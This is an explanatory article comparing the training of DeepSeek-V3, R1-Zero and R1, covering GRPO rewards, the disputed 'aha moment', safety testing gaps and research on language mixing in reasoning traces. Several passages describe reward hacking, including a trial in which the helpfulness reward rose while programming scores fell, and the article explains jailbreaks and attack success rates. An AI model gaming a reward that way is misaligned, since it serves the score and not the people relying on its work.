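# How DeepSeek-R1 differs in safety and behaviour from DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

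## How DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 were trained

DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3, released in December 2024, is a conventional chat model that answers straight away. R1-Zero and R1, released in January 2025, are reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. DeepSeek built all three on the same base model and published the weights of each, the learned numbers that make up a model. OpenAI had offered its own reasoning model, o1, only as a hosted product, with no base model for comparison, so outsiders had little means of telling which parts of its training produced which behaviours. With the DeepSeek models, they can try to work out how heavy reinforcement learning on maths and code affects the rest of a model's behaviour, from the language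 it writes in to how readily it helps with something dangerous.

How much a comparison of these models can prove depends on how DeepSeek trained each one, and their training history is more complicated than a reader would guess from their names.

### Training, refusals and jailbreaks

Developers first pretrain a language model by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. It may answer a question or follow it with more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Developers then turn the base model into a usable assistant through post-training, which usually has two parts.

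In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example answers. This takes little compute and gives predictable results, but the model can only become as good as the examples. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's paper on the two reasoning models, that it can also hold back a model's reasoning, which is why DeepSeek built R1-Zero. They say people who write out solutions tend to leave out the backtracking and checking, so a model that copies them may never find a better way to reason.

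Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. The model makes several attempts at a question, a scorer rates them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a fixed rule, such as whether the final number matches the answer key, or a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A fixed rule is hard to exploit, but it only works where an answer can be right or wrong. A reward model can score a poem or a piece of advice, but it carries a risk of reward hacking, in which the model being trained drifts towards answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek trained V3, R1-Zero and R1 with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt relative to the others at the same question. Training is outcome-based when the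 reward depends on a correct final result and the content of the working is not scored.

The written working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. R1 puts it between two markers before the answer, and anyone who runs the model can read it.

A refusal is an answer that declines a request, typically because the request is harmful. Base models do not refuse consistently, and chat models learn to refuse in post-training. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Testers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gets such an answer. This rate depends heavily on which requests the testers chose, which attack they used and who judged the answers, so rates from different tests are hard to compare, and it is fairer to compare two models within the same test. Some testers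 instead ask harmful questions directly, without a jailbreak, and report an unsafe rate, the share of responses that a judge labels unsafe. Results also depend on where the testers ran the model, because DeepSeek's hosted service adds an external filter, called the risk control system, that is not part of the weights.

### One base model, three siblings

DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 were all built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It has 671 billion parameters (weights) in a mixture-of-experts design, which means that each token passes through only a selected part of the network, in this case 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English.

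According to Guo and colleagues, V3-Base was pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data. They acknowledge that the text included a great deal of maths and code, and with it a great deal of worked reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base had therefore been trained on many step-by-step solutions before reinforcement learning began, and it may well have been trained on examples of other companies' chatbots refusing requests.

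DeepSeek made V3, R1-Zero and R1 separately, each from V3-Base. It did not train R1 from V3's weights, although people often call V3 the predecessor of R1, and V3 was released first, on 26 December 2024, with R1 following on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). Guo and colleagues reserve the word "predecessor" for R1-Zero. DeepSeek used text from R1-Zero to make R1, but not its weights.

R1 and V3 were both trained from the same base model, so R1 may never have acquired any caution that V3 has and R1 lacks. If R1 were V3 with reinforcement learning added, that caution would have to have been lost during the added training.

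DeepSeek also released six distilled models, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It fine-tuned them on R1's training samples and used no reinforcement learning. Their base models came from other companies, so those samples are their only link to DeepSeek's other models.

Because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run these models without DeepSeek's filter, inspect their traces and train them further. Guo and colleagues concede that further training can also undo the models' safety training. DeepSeek has since replaced these models. Its release list, last updated on 17 October 2026, continues through V3.1, V3.2 and V4 to V4.1-Flash.

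DeepSeek released a revised V3 in March 2025 (V3-0324) and a revised R1 in May 2025 (R1-0528). A safety tester who writes only "V3" or "R1" may therefore have tested a later model than the ones described here.

### V3's chat training

To produce V3, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on 1.5 million examples and then applied reinforcement learning, using rules to score the answers it could check and a reward model to score the rest (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

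The examples came from two sources. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers and human annotators checked them. For maths, programming contests and logic puzzles, DeepSeek drew on "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". So V3, supposedly a non-reasoning model, learned partly from a reasoning model. DeepSeek does not identify that model further, but it was presumably an earlier version than the public R1, since V3 came out first.

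R1's answers were accurate but too long, badly formatted and often overthought, so DeepSeek did not train V3 directly on them. For each subject, it trained a separate expert model on two versions of every problem, one with an ordinary answer and one with the R1 answer and an instruction to reflect and verify. It then applied reinforcement learning until the expert blended the two styles without the instruction, and kept the best of the expert's output as training examples for V3.

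The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives a rough idea of how much of R1's behaviour survived this process, based on a trial with the older V2.5. Adding R1-derived data raised V2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 74.6% to 83.2%, and lengthened its average answer there from 769 tokens to 1,510. The data made a real difference to how the model works through a problem. V3 writes no separate reasoning trace, but because its training also included R1-derived data, it is an imperfect baseline for measuring how R1 differs.

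The report describes no safety data, such as refusal examples, and no reward for harmlessness, so the origin of any refusals V3 gives is undocumented. DeepSeek may still have used safety data, since companies often leave it out of technical reports.

### R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero had the simplest training of the three: reinforcement learning on V3-Base with checkable problems, and rule-based rewards for a correct answer in the required format. It read well to the answer key and badly to people, and R1 was DeepSeek's attempt to keep the reasoning and fix the rest. Guo and colleagues describe four stages:

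1. Cold start. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand edited reasoning examples, largely reworked from R1-Zero's own traces.
2. First reinforcement learning stage. The model practised on reasoning problems, as R1-Zero had, with an added language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. The model from stage 2 generated some 600,000 reasoning samples, of which DeepSeek kept only correct ones; another 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and the like.
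4. Second reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek mixed checkable problems with general requests, which two reward models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness.

In stage 3, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the new samples instead of continuing to train the model from stage 2. This carried over text generated in the first two stages, but not the weights trained in them. The released R1 therefore got much of its reasoning by imitating a model trained with reinforcement learning, and then went through another round of reinforcement learning itself.

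Most of the 800,000 samples are maths or code. Guo and colleagues count 395,285 for maths, 211,129 for code and 177,812 for general tasks, which make up 22% of the total. General samples average about 1,420 tokens, against more than 6,000 for maths and 7,400 for code. Multiplying the counts by these averages puts general samples at roughly 6% of the text. Any refusal examples would have to be in that 6%, but Guo and colleagues list no category for them.

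DeepSeek trained explicitly for safety only in stage 4, using 12,000 questions on harmlessness and 66,000 on helpfulness. It trained with reward models for only hundreds of steps because they are prone to reward hacking. In one trial with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the score on programming contests fell.

DeepSeek also used V3 to prepare R1's training data. V3 cleaned up the cold-start traces, judged some of the stage 3 answers that simple rules could not check, and generated short pieces of reasoning for some of the non-reasoning tasks. Stage 3 also reused parts of V3's own fine-tuning data unchanged.

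### What each comparison isolates

The table compares the training recipes. A GPU hour is one hour on one of the Nvidia H800 chips DeepSeek used, and the figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

| | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 1.5 million | none | a few thousand, then about 800,000 from a fresh start |
| Source of reward | rules and a reward model | rules | rules, then rules and reward models |
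| Post-training, GPU hours | 5,000 | 101,000 | 41,000, plus 5,000 to make the supervised data |
| Safety training that DeepSeek describes | none | none | 12,000 harmlessness questions in the last stage |

Comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero is the cleanest way to see what reinforcement learning changed. The only other difference is a short template that DeepSeek wrapped around each question, and a tester can use the same template with V3-Base. If R1-Zero then mixes languages in its reasoning traces and V3-Base does not, reinforcement learning caused the mixing, though another training run might have gone somewhat differently. The comparison is less informative about safety because V3-Base had no refusal training, so reinforcement learning had little to weaken. If R1-Zero helps with harmful requests, that would show that practice at maths does not teach a model to refuse, which hardly anyone expected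 it to do.

Comparing R1-Zero with R1 shows the combined effect of the changes DeepSeek made to fix R1-Zero's problems. R1 added the edited examples, the language reward, the 800,000 samples and the harmlessness training. It also had well under half as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, measured in GPU hours. A difference between the two models could come from any of these changes. DeepSeek's scores for three intermediate versions of R1 help separate their effects, but only for the abilities DeepSeek chose to measure.

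Most outside safety tests compare V3 with R1, which is the weakest of the comparisons for working out causes because the models' whole post-training recipes differ. They had different supervised data, rewards and lengths of training, and only R1 writes a reasoning trace. R1's documented safety training was also the more explicit. If R1 nonetheless proves easier to jailbreak, reinforcement learning on maths and code may have weakened its tendency to refuse, but it may equally have had too few refusal examples to begin with, among several billion tokens of algebra and programming.

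V3 learned some of R1's reasoning style, and R1 trained on some of V3's chat data, which probably makes the two models more alike. V3 may already show mild effects of reasoning training, so comparing it with R1 could understate the full effect.

A proper test of whether reinforcement learning erodes refusals would start from V3 with its refusals in place, add reinforcement learning on maths and code only, and compare the number of refusals before and after. Neither R1-Zero nor R1 was trained this way.

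## DeepSeek's training record: what reinforcement learning alone did to R1-Zero

DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1-Zero, most of the settings and some measurements from the training run. A reader can use these to work out what the training rewarded and what it did not target, and compare that with how R1-Zero turned out.

### One GRPO update, step by step

A reinforcement learning algorithm has to decide whether an answer was better or worse than the model usually manages. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that many developers use for language models, does this with a second network of roughly the model's own size, which learns to predict the eventual reward from a half-written answer. *DeepSeek-R1* raises two objections to it. The second network is expensive, and its predictions are hard to get right for long reasoning traces, because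 the model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. GRPO does without the second network and compares the model's answers with one another:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 of them in R1-Zero's case.
2. A program gives each answer a reward according to fixed rules.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which is positive if the answer beat the group's average and negative if it fell short: *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation. Here *r* is the answer's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.
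4. Training changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

In symbols, step 4 maximises the average over the group of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*) − *βD*

where *ρ* is the probability of the answer under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Once *ρ* has moved past the band around 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, the answer stops pushing the weights any further, so no single batch can change the model too much. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, a frozen copy of itself, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

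Each answer has a single advantage, which applies to every word in it. So if a correct answer contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, so the model trained on about 5.3 million of its own answers. DeepSeek says this amounted to 1.6 passes through the training questions. That would imply about 208,000 questions, but the sets it lists add up to fewer than 90,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1's reasoning, describes the questions as coming from "unknown sources". DeepSeek's paper says the questions will be released, but has "xxx" where the address should be.

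### What the rewards measured

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for format, which it added together. For a maths problem, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the code against test cases, and for multiple-choice questions in science and logic, it checked the chosen option. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check whether they are correct. The format reward was for putting the reasoning trace between the required markers.

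DeepSeek does not give the size of the format reward, so the values in this example are illustrative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, good formatting earns another 1, and R1-Zero writes 16 well-formatted answers to a problem, of which 4 are correct. The four correct answers each get a reward of 2 and the other twelve get 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (2 − 1.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (1 − 1.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The format reward has no effect on these advantages because all 16 answers earned it.

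Now suppose that two of the correct traces switch between English and Chinese, while all twelve wrong ones are entirely in English. The advantages stay the same, because the rules check only the final answer and the markers, so GRPO makes the two mixed traces more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. The rules don't favour mixing either, and a model that reasoned best in English alone would have kept doing so. Explaining why R1-Zero mixed languages requires experiments.

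The reward rules also did not score whether a person could follow the reasoning trace, or reward caution. A refusal would have counted as a wrong answer, and none of the reasoning questions that DeepSeek lists called for a refusal.

The formula also limits what R1-Zero could learn. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If none is correct, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. V3-Base therefore had to solve a problem occasionally before GRPO could teach it to solve that problem often. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tested this kind of training on a range of open base models and found that the training fails when the difficulty of the questions does not suit the base model's existing ability. Similarly, when DeepSeek tried it on two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion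 parameters, their answers grew longer and more repetitive, and their scores on its main maths test barely improved.

### The penalty for drifting

Developers who train a chat model with a reward model usually penalise the chat model for diverging from its starting version. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. They add that rule-based rewards remove this concern, since an answer key is just as accurate on strange text as on ordinary text.

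DeepSeek kept a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with *β* set to 0.001, but every 400 steps it replaced that model with the latest version of R1-Zero. The 10,400-step run therefore had 26 stretches, each with its own reference model. The penalty slowed R1-Zero's movement within each stretch but did not tie it to V3-Base over the whole run. DeepSeek replaced the reference model to give R1-Zero room to explore over thousands of steps.

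After the first 400 steps, the penalty no longer held V3-Base behaviours that the rules did not reward near their original level. Any that persisted did so because they helped with the answers or because training happened not to discourage them.

### What changed over 10,400 steps

R1-Zero became much better at maths during training. Its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common answer from many attempts was used. On MATH, a larger set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, R1-Zero quickly reached 90 to 95% on the three easiest levels. Its score on the hardest level improved most, from about 55% to 90%.

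The answers also became much longer. Liu and colleagues ran V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same 500 MATH questions. The average correct answer was 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer was 1,039 and 8,206, about an eightfold increase in both cases.

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the longer reasoning "solely" to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". This is hard to accept in full, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200 and acknowledges that length and performance both jumped as a result. Length had already been rising steadily, so the higher limit does not explain the whole trend.

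DeepSeek also counted ten words, chosen by three people, that it took as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training, which could reflect more reflection or just longer answers. DeepSeek does not make clear whether it adjusted for length. If it counted words per answer, the rise is no more than one would expect from answers eight times as long, though this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any long English text.

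The count for "wait" alone is better evidence of a real change, since it did not simply follow the length of the answers. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents the surge as a distinct stage in the model's development. But the surge came at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit, and nobody can say how much of it would have happened anyway without a second run that kept the old limit.

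Other changes made R1-Zero worse to use. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, though DeepSeek does not say how often. After the trace, R1-Zero typically gave only the final result, without the explanation a user might expect. The final result was enough for grading against the answer key. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero gave badly formatted answers more often than V3-Base. This is odd because R1-Zero was trained with a format reward, and they do not explain it. Their checker may have expected a different format from DeepSeek's.

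DeepSeek notes that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas the later R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose R1's style because it thought users would find it more engaging, but it warns that the style may lead them to trust the model too much. The thinking-aloud voice many people associate with R1 is partly a product decision, so R1-Zero's traces are a better guide to what reinforcement learning produces on its own.

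### Abilities lost and abilities never trained

R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. V3 had been through chat training and R1-Zero had not, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole gap where R1-Zero trails V3. Scores for V3-Base help distinguish the abilities R1-Zero lost during reinforcement learning from those it never had. The table gives DeepSeek's figures, with a dash where it published none.

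| Test | What it measures | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | obeying explicit instructions | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | how often a judge prefers the answer | – | 70.0 | 24.7 |
| MMLU | general knowledge, multiple choice | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Codeforces | programming contests, as a rating | – | 1134 | 1444 |
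| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in a set format | – | 49.6 | 12.2 |

IF-Eval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. R1-Zero scored 39.5 points below V3. It lost 12 of those points during reinforcement learning, since V3-Base had scored 58.6 before that training began. V3 gained the other 27.5 points from its chat training. Comparing R1-Zero only with V3 would therefore make the loss from reinforcement learning look more than three times as large as it does when measured against the base model.

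Even the 12 points are uncertain, because V3-Base's score may depend a good deal on how DeepSeek prompted it. Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base often continues a question instead of answering it unless the tester puts the question in a suitable template. R1-Zero may also have lost points on instructions about the form of an answer, because it tends to end with a bare result.

V3-Base has no AlpacaEval score, so the 45-point gap between V3 and R1-Zero cannot be divided up in the same way. In this test, another model chooses between two answers, and DeepSeek gave that model only the text after the reasoning trace. If R1-Zero wrote a long trace and then only a line or two, most of its output was not judged. The low score is a fair measure of R1-Zero as a chat assistant, but it may understate what the model could work out.

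R1-Zero matched or beat V3-Base on MMLU and SimpleQA, so reinforcement learning on checkable problems did not cause a broad loss of general knowledge. R1-Zero was better than V3 at contest programming but far worse on Aider-Polyglot, where a model has to return its changes to existing code in a required format. It seems to have had trouble mainly with following requests and presenting its answers in the requested form.

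### The dispute over the "aha moment"

DeepSeek's larger claim about R1-Zero is that reflection emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone teaching it. In its best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was working on the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. Partway through the algebra, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the original equation. The published excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so it does not show whether starting again helped.

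V3-Base showed reflection without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training did not create this behaviour. Other researchers had already found signs of reflection in the base models that people used to imitate R1-Zero, but they had not tested V3-Base. Liu and colleagues tested it on 500 MATH questions, using R1-Zero's template, and counted reflection only where a keyword search and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both detected it. They found "a decent amount". In one answer, V3-Base wrote "Aha!" on spotting a useful identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it inserted an "awkward silence" as a stage direction and went on, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This reads like a post on a maths forum, and V3-Base may well have learned the style from such posts.

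Liu and colleagues' measure is generous to the base model, since it counted a question if any one of eight answers to it contained reflection. But it is stricter than DeepSeek's in leaving out the keyword "wait", which produced too many false positives. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports, however, that phrases beginning with "wait" often mark reconsideration. The two sets of results are compatible. V3-Base could already write "wait" and go back over its work, but it seldom did, and R1-Zero did so far more often.

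Replications by other groups also suggest that self-reflection and the dramatic wording are separate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reports that one group found self-reflection before any training, while another trained a model that corrected itself in complex ways without exclaiming about it. A model announcing an insight is therefore weak evidence of when it learned to check its work.

DeepSeek comes close to the sceptics' view in its own appendix. It writes that V3-Base could already produce plausible solutions because its pretraining text included worked reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. DeepSeek does answer the narrower suspicion that its models picked up their reasoning from the output of OpenAI's o1. It applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1, and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against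 7.9% for the version with ordinary chat training. Text from o1 cannot explain that gain, though people's own written corrections in the pretraining data still could.

The evidence better fits the view that V3-Base already reflected occasionally and reinforcement learning made this routine, so "emerged" is too strong a word for reflection in R1-Zero. The rise in accuracy is undisputed, and Liu and colleagues confirm that R1-Zero solved most of the problems V3-Base had got wrong.

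It is less clear how much the reflection contributed to that rise. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, collected 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained reflection with those that did not. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Reflection could still have helped on those questions if the model was more likely to stop and check when an attempt was already going badly, since those attempts would otherwise have been less accurate. Liu and colleagues also allow that reflection may have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

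Liu and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation for some of the extra length. The version of GRPO they analyse divides each answer's effect by its number of tokens, so it penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones. At the same advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a 1,000-token answer does. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained a small Qwen model, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy did not fall.

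It is doubtful that this happened to R1-Zero. The formula in DeepSeek's paper treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by its length, though the paper does not include the training code that would settle the matter. The lengths that Liu and colleagues measured do not suggest it either. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones in V3-Base and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero, but the ratio should have risen if the algorithm had been stretching wrong answers in particular. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero failed on fewer and probably harder questions, but harder questions would also tend to raise the ratio.

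### No safety scores for R1-Zero

DeepSeek's safety tables cover V3 and R1 but not R1-Zero. Searches found no outside safety test of R1-Zero either, although someone may have run one. There is therefore no known published figure for how often it refuses harmful requests or how its refusals compare with V3-Base's.

The training record offers only indirect evidence about refusals. R1-Zero's drop on IF-Eval suggests that reinforcement learning can weaken a behaviour it never rewards, even when the training questions are unrelated to it. Neither the rewards nor the penalty for drifting would have protected any refusals that V3-Base had picked up in pretraining. But R1-Zero kept its general knowledge under the same conditions, so a loss of refusals was not inevitable, and IF-Eval is a poor measure of refusals because it tests instruction following.

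A tester could give V3-Base and R1-Zero the same harmful requests and count the refusals, though V3-Base probably refuses so rarely that a small drop in R1-Zero's refusals would be hard to detect.

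## Experiments on language mixing and unreadable reasoning

DeepSeek's reward rules did not score language or readability, so R1-Zero's mixed-language, hard-to-read traces could have been a by-product of training or could have helped it reach correct answers. Requiring a model to write readably would reduce its ability if mixing languages helps it reason, but would have little effect if mixing is only a by-product.

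### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward to the rewards for accuracy and format:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

The reward ranges from 0 to 1. DeepSeek added it directly to the total, so a wrong answer can earn it too.

The earlier example had 16 well-formatted answers, four of them correct, with accuracy and format assumed to be worth 1 each. If two of the correct traces are entirely in the target language, the other two are only 60% in it, and the twelve wrong ones are entirely in it, the rewards are 3, 2.6 and 2, with a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.361. The consistent correct answers then have an advantage of (3 − 2.2) / 0.361, or about +2.22, the mixed correct answers have +1.11, and the wrong ones have −0.55. Without the language reward, all four correct answers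 would have had +1.73. The language reward therefore discourages mixing, but GRPO still makes a correct mixed answer more likely because its advantage is positive.

On an easy question, by contrast, if all 16 answers are correct and two are 60% consistent, those two have an advantage of about −2.65 and the other fourteen have +0.38. The reward therefore strongly discourages language mixing on questions the model always solves, and does so much less on questions it rarely solves.

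DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, with and without the reward. Language consistency gradually fell during training without the reward and held steady with it. Maths scores were comparable in both cases, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this small loss because people find consistent text easier to read.

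Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, cite this as a finding about R1 itself, writing that discouraging mixing reduced R1's accuracy. But DeepSeek ran the experiment on a much smaller model that had already learned to imitate R1's text, so it shows little about how much R1 or R1-Zero gained from mixing. The small model's maths scores also held up, which would be surprising if mixing were important for mathematical reasoning.

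### Mixing before and after reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues tested V3-Base, R1-Zero, V3 and R1 on the MATH-500 problems in English and in Chinese translation. They removed formulas and common mathematical terms from the answers, then counted how often the remaining text changed language. If R1-Zero mixed languages more than V3-Base, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause.

| | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
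|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese problems with at least one switch | 32.2% | 8.4% | 10.9% | 27.1% |
| Average switches per Chinese problem | 9.95 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 4.39 |
| Share of text not in Chinese, on Chinese problems | 2.53% | 0.08% | 0.82% | 0.38% |
| English problems with at least one switch | 4.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues' results don't support a reliable comparison of R1-Zero with either its base model, V3-Base, or R1, although R1-Zero switched languages less than both. DeepSeek had specifically trained R1 to use language consistently. V3-Base often rambled about irrelevant things and did not stop, so Li and colleagues leave it out of their interpretation. They also used greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable next token, and suggest this may be why their result for R1-Zero contradicts DeepSeek's account. During training, DeepSeek sampled tokens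 at random according to their probability, which gives words from the other language more chances to appear.

R1-Zero wrote more text in languages other than Chinese than R1 did, despite switching far less often. This suggests that it stayed in the other language longer after each switch. Readers would probably be more bothered by a whole passage in the wrong language than by a stray English word, which may explain some of the disagreement with DeepSeek.

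Li and colleagues show more clearly that reinforcement learning can increase mixing. They tested successive versions of a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters during GRPO training. On English maths problems, the share of answers that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. At step 800, mixed answers scored 0.68 on average, against 0.44 for single-language answers, so GRPO would have reinforced the mixed ones. At step 1,200, however, single-language answers scored higher, by 0.61 to 0.56, although Li and colleagues call the advantage of mixed answers consistent. The samples also seem to have been small, since every percentage they give is a multiple of 1/64. If each came from 64 answers, only nine of those at step 1,200 were in a single language.

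The effect can be much larger in a language the model is weaker in. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), researchers used GRPO to train the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model on school arithmetic in Ukrainian. The share of its words in Ukrainian fell from about 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from about 54% to 71%. The researchers attribute this to a self-reinforcing process in which the model occasionally reasons in English, those traces are correct more often, and GRPO then makes English more likely. A language-consistency reward almost entirely prevented the switch but modestly reduced accuracy.

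After the same training in Chinese, however, Llama-3.2 and a small Qwen model both kept more than 90% of their words in Chinese on the arithmetic test. V3-Base had learned from a great deal of Chinese and English, so R1-Zero probably had less to gain from changing language than Llama did in Ukrainian. But it may still have gained something on hard problems. The small Qwen model kept to Korean when it trained on easy arithmetic, but when the researchers added harder problems, the Korean share of its words on the arithmetic test fell to 14.5%.

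A model can also learn to mix languages by imitation. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) measured mixing by the entropy of the languages in a trace, which is zero for a single language and rises as the mixture becomes more even. Across six languages, the entropy averaged 0.07 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.23 for the distilled R1 model that DeepSeek built on it without reinforcement learning.

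Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models usually returned to the user's language for the final answer. This is less reliable on hard questions. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could reason in any language but had to give its final answer in a specified one. At the highest difficulty, it answered in the specified language less than 90% of the time for six of the eight languages tested.

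### Forcing a model to use one language

Researchers can test whether mixing languages helps a model by preventing it from switching languages and measuring its accuracy. Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, which mixed languages on 77.4% of the Chinese MATH-500 problems. When they blocked English words so that it could reason only in Chinese, its accuracy fell from 90.6% by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points (*p* = 0.0017).

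This is evidence that mixing helped, but blocking words is a crude intervention. QwQ often switched for a single technical term, such as "undefined", or to write the heading "Final Answer" in English. Blocking words a model has learned to use may cause errors even if English offers no advantage for reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint itself may reduce performance. The result also reversed on 118 fill-in questions from China's university entrance exam, where QwQ did better when it had to stay in Chinese. They attribute this to QwQ being stronger in Chinese on such questions but habitually switching to English anyway.

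They then tested individual language switches by generating the rest of the answer with and without each one. Their main MATH-500 set contained 8,787 switches, some of which they had inserted themselves. About 81% made no difference to whether the answer was correct, 10% turned a wrong answer into a correct one and 9% did the reverse. This near balance is roughly what one would expect if switching language changed the reasoning without systematically improving or harming it.

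Some language switches might still be predictably useful. Li and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from QwQ's internal activations whether a switch would help, and used it to block or force switches during generation. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 percentage points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on the exam questions, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 across five random splits of the problems. Each split left about 100 MATH-500 problems and 24 exam questions for testing, so the average gains amount to one or two MATH-500 problems and less than one exam question. This is weak evidence that the probe had learned when to switch.

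Wang and colleagues restricted which scripts three distilled R1 models could reason in while solving logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On Hindi puzzles, forcing the models to reason in Latin script raised their accuracy by 44% to 115%. On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the models did worst when they had to reason in the language's own script. But on English, French and Chinese puzzles, they did about as well in the native script as with no restriction, and worse in the other script.

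Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one of them. The benefit in these puzzles seems to have come from reasoning in a language the model knew well, rather than from alternating between two. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. On puzzles in those languages, restricting the distilled models to the native script lowered their performance little, if at all. Wang and colleagues did not test R1-Zero itself.

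Restricting a finished model to one language may also exaggerate how much the restriction hurts performance, because the model was not trained under it. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, used GRPO to train nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, rewarding some versions for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the question. In the languages used for training, the versions that reasoned in English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in Chinese, French, Japanese or German. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) likewise found that a language-consistency reward reduced accuracy, especially in languages with little training data.

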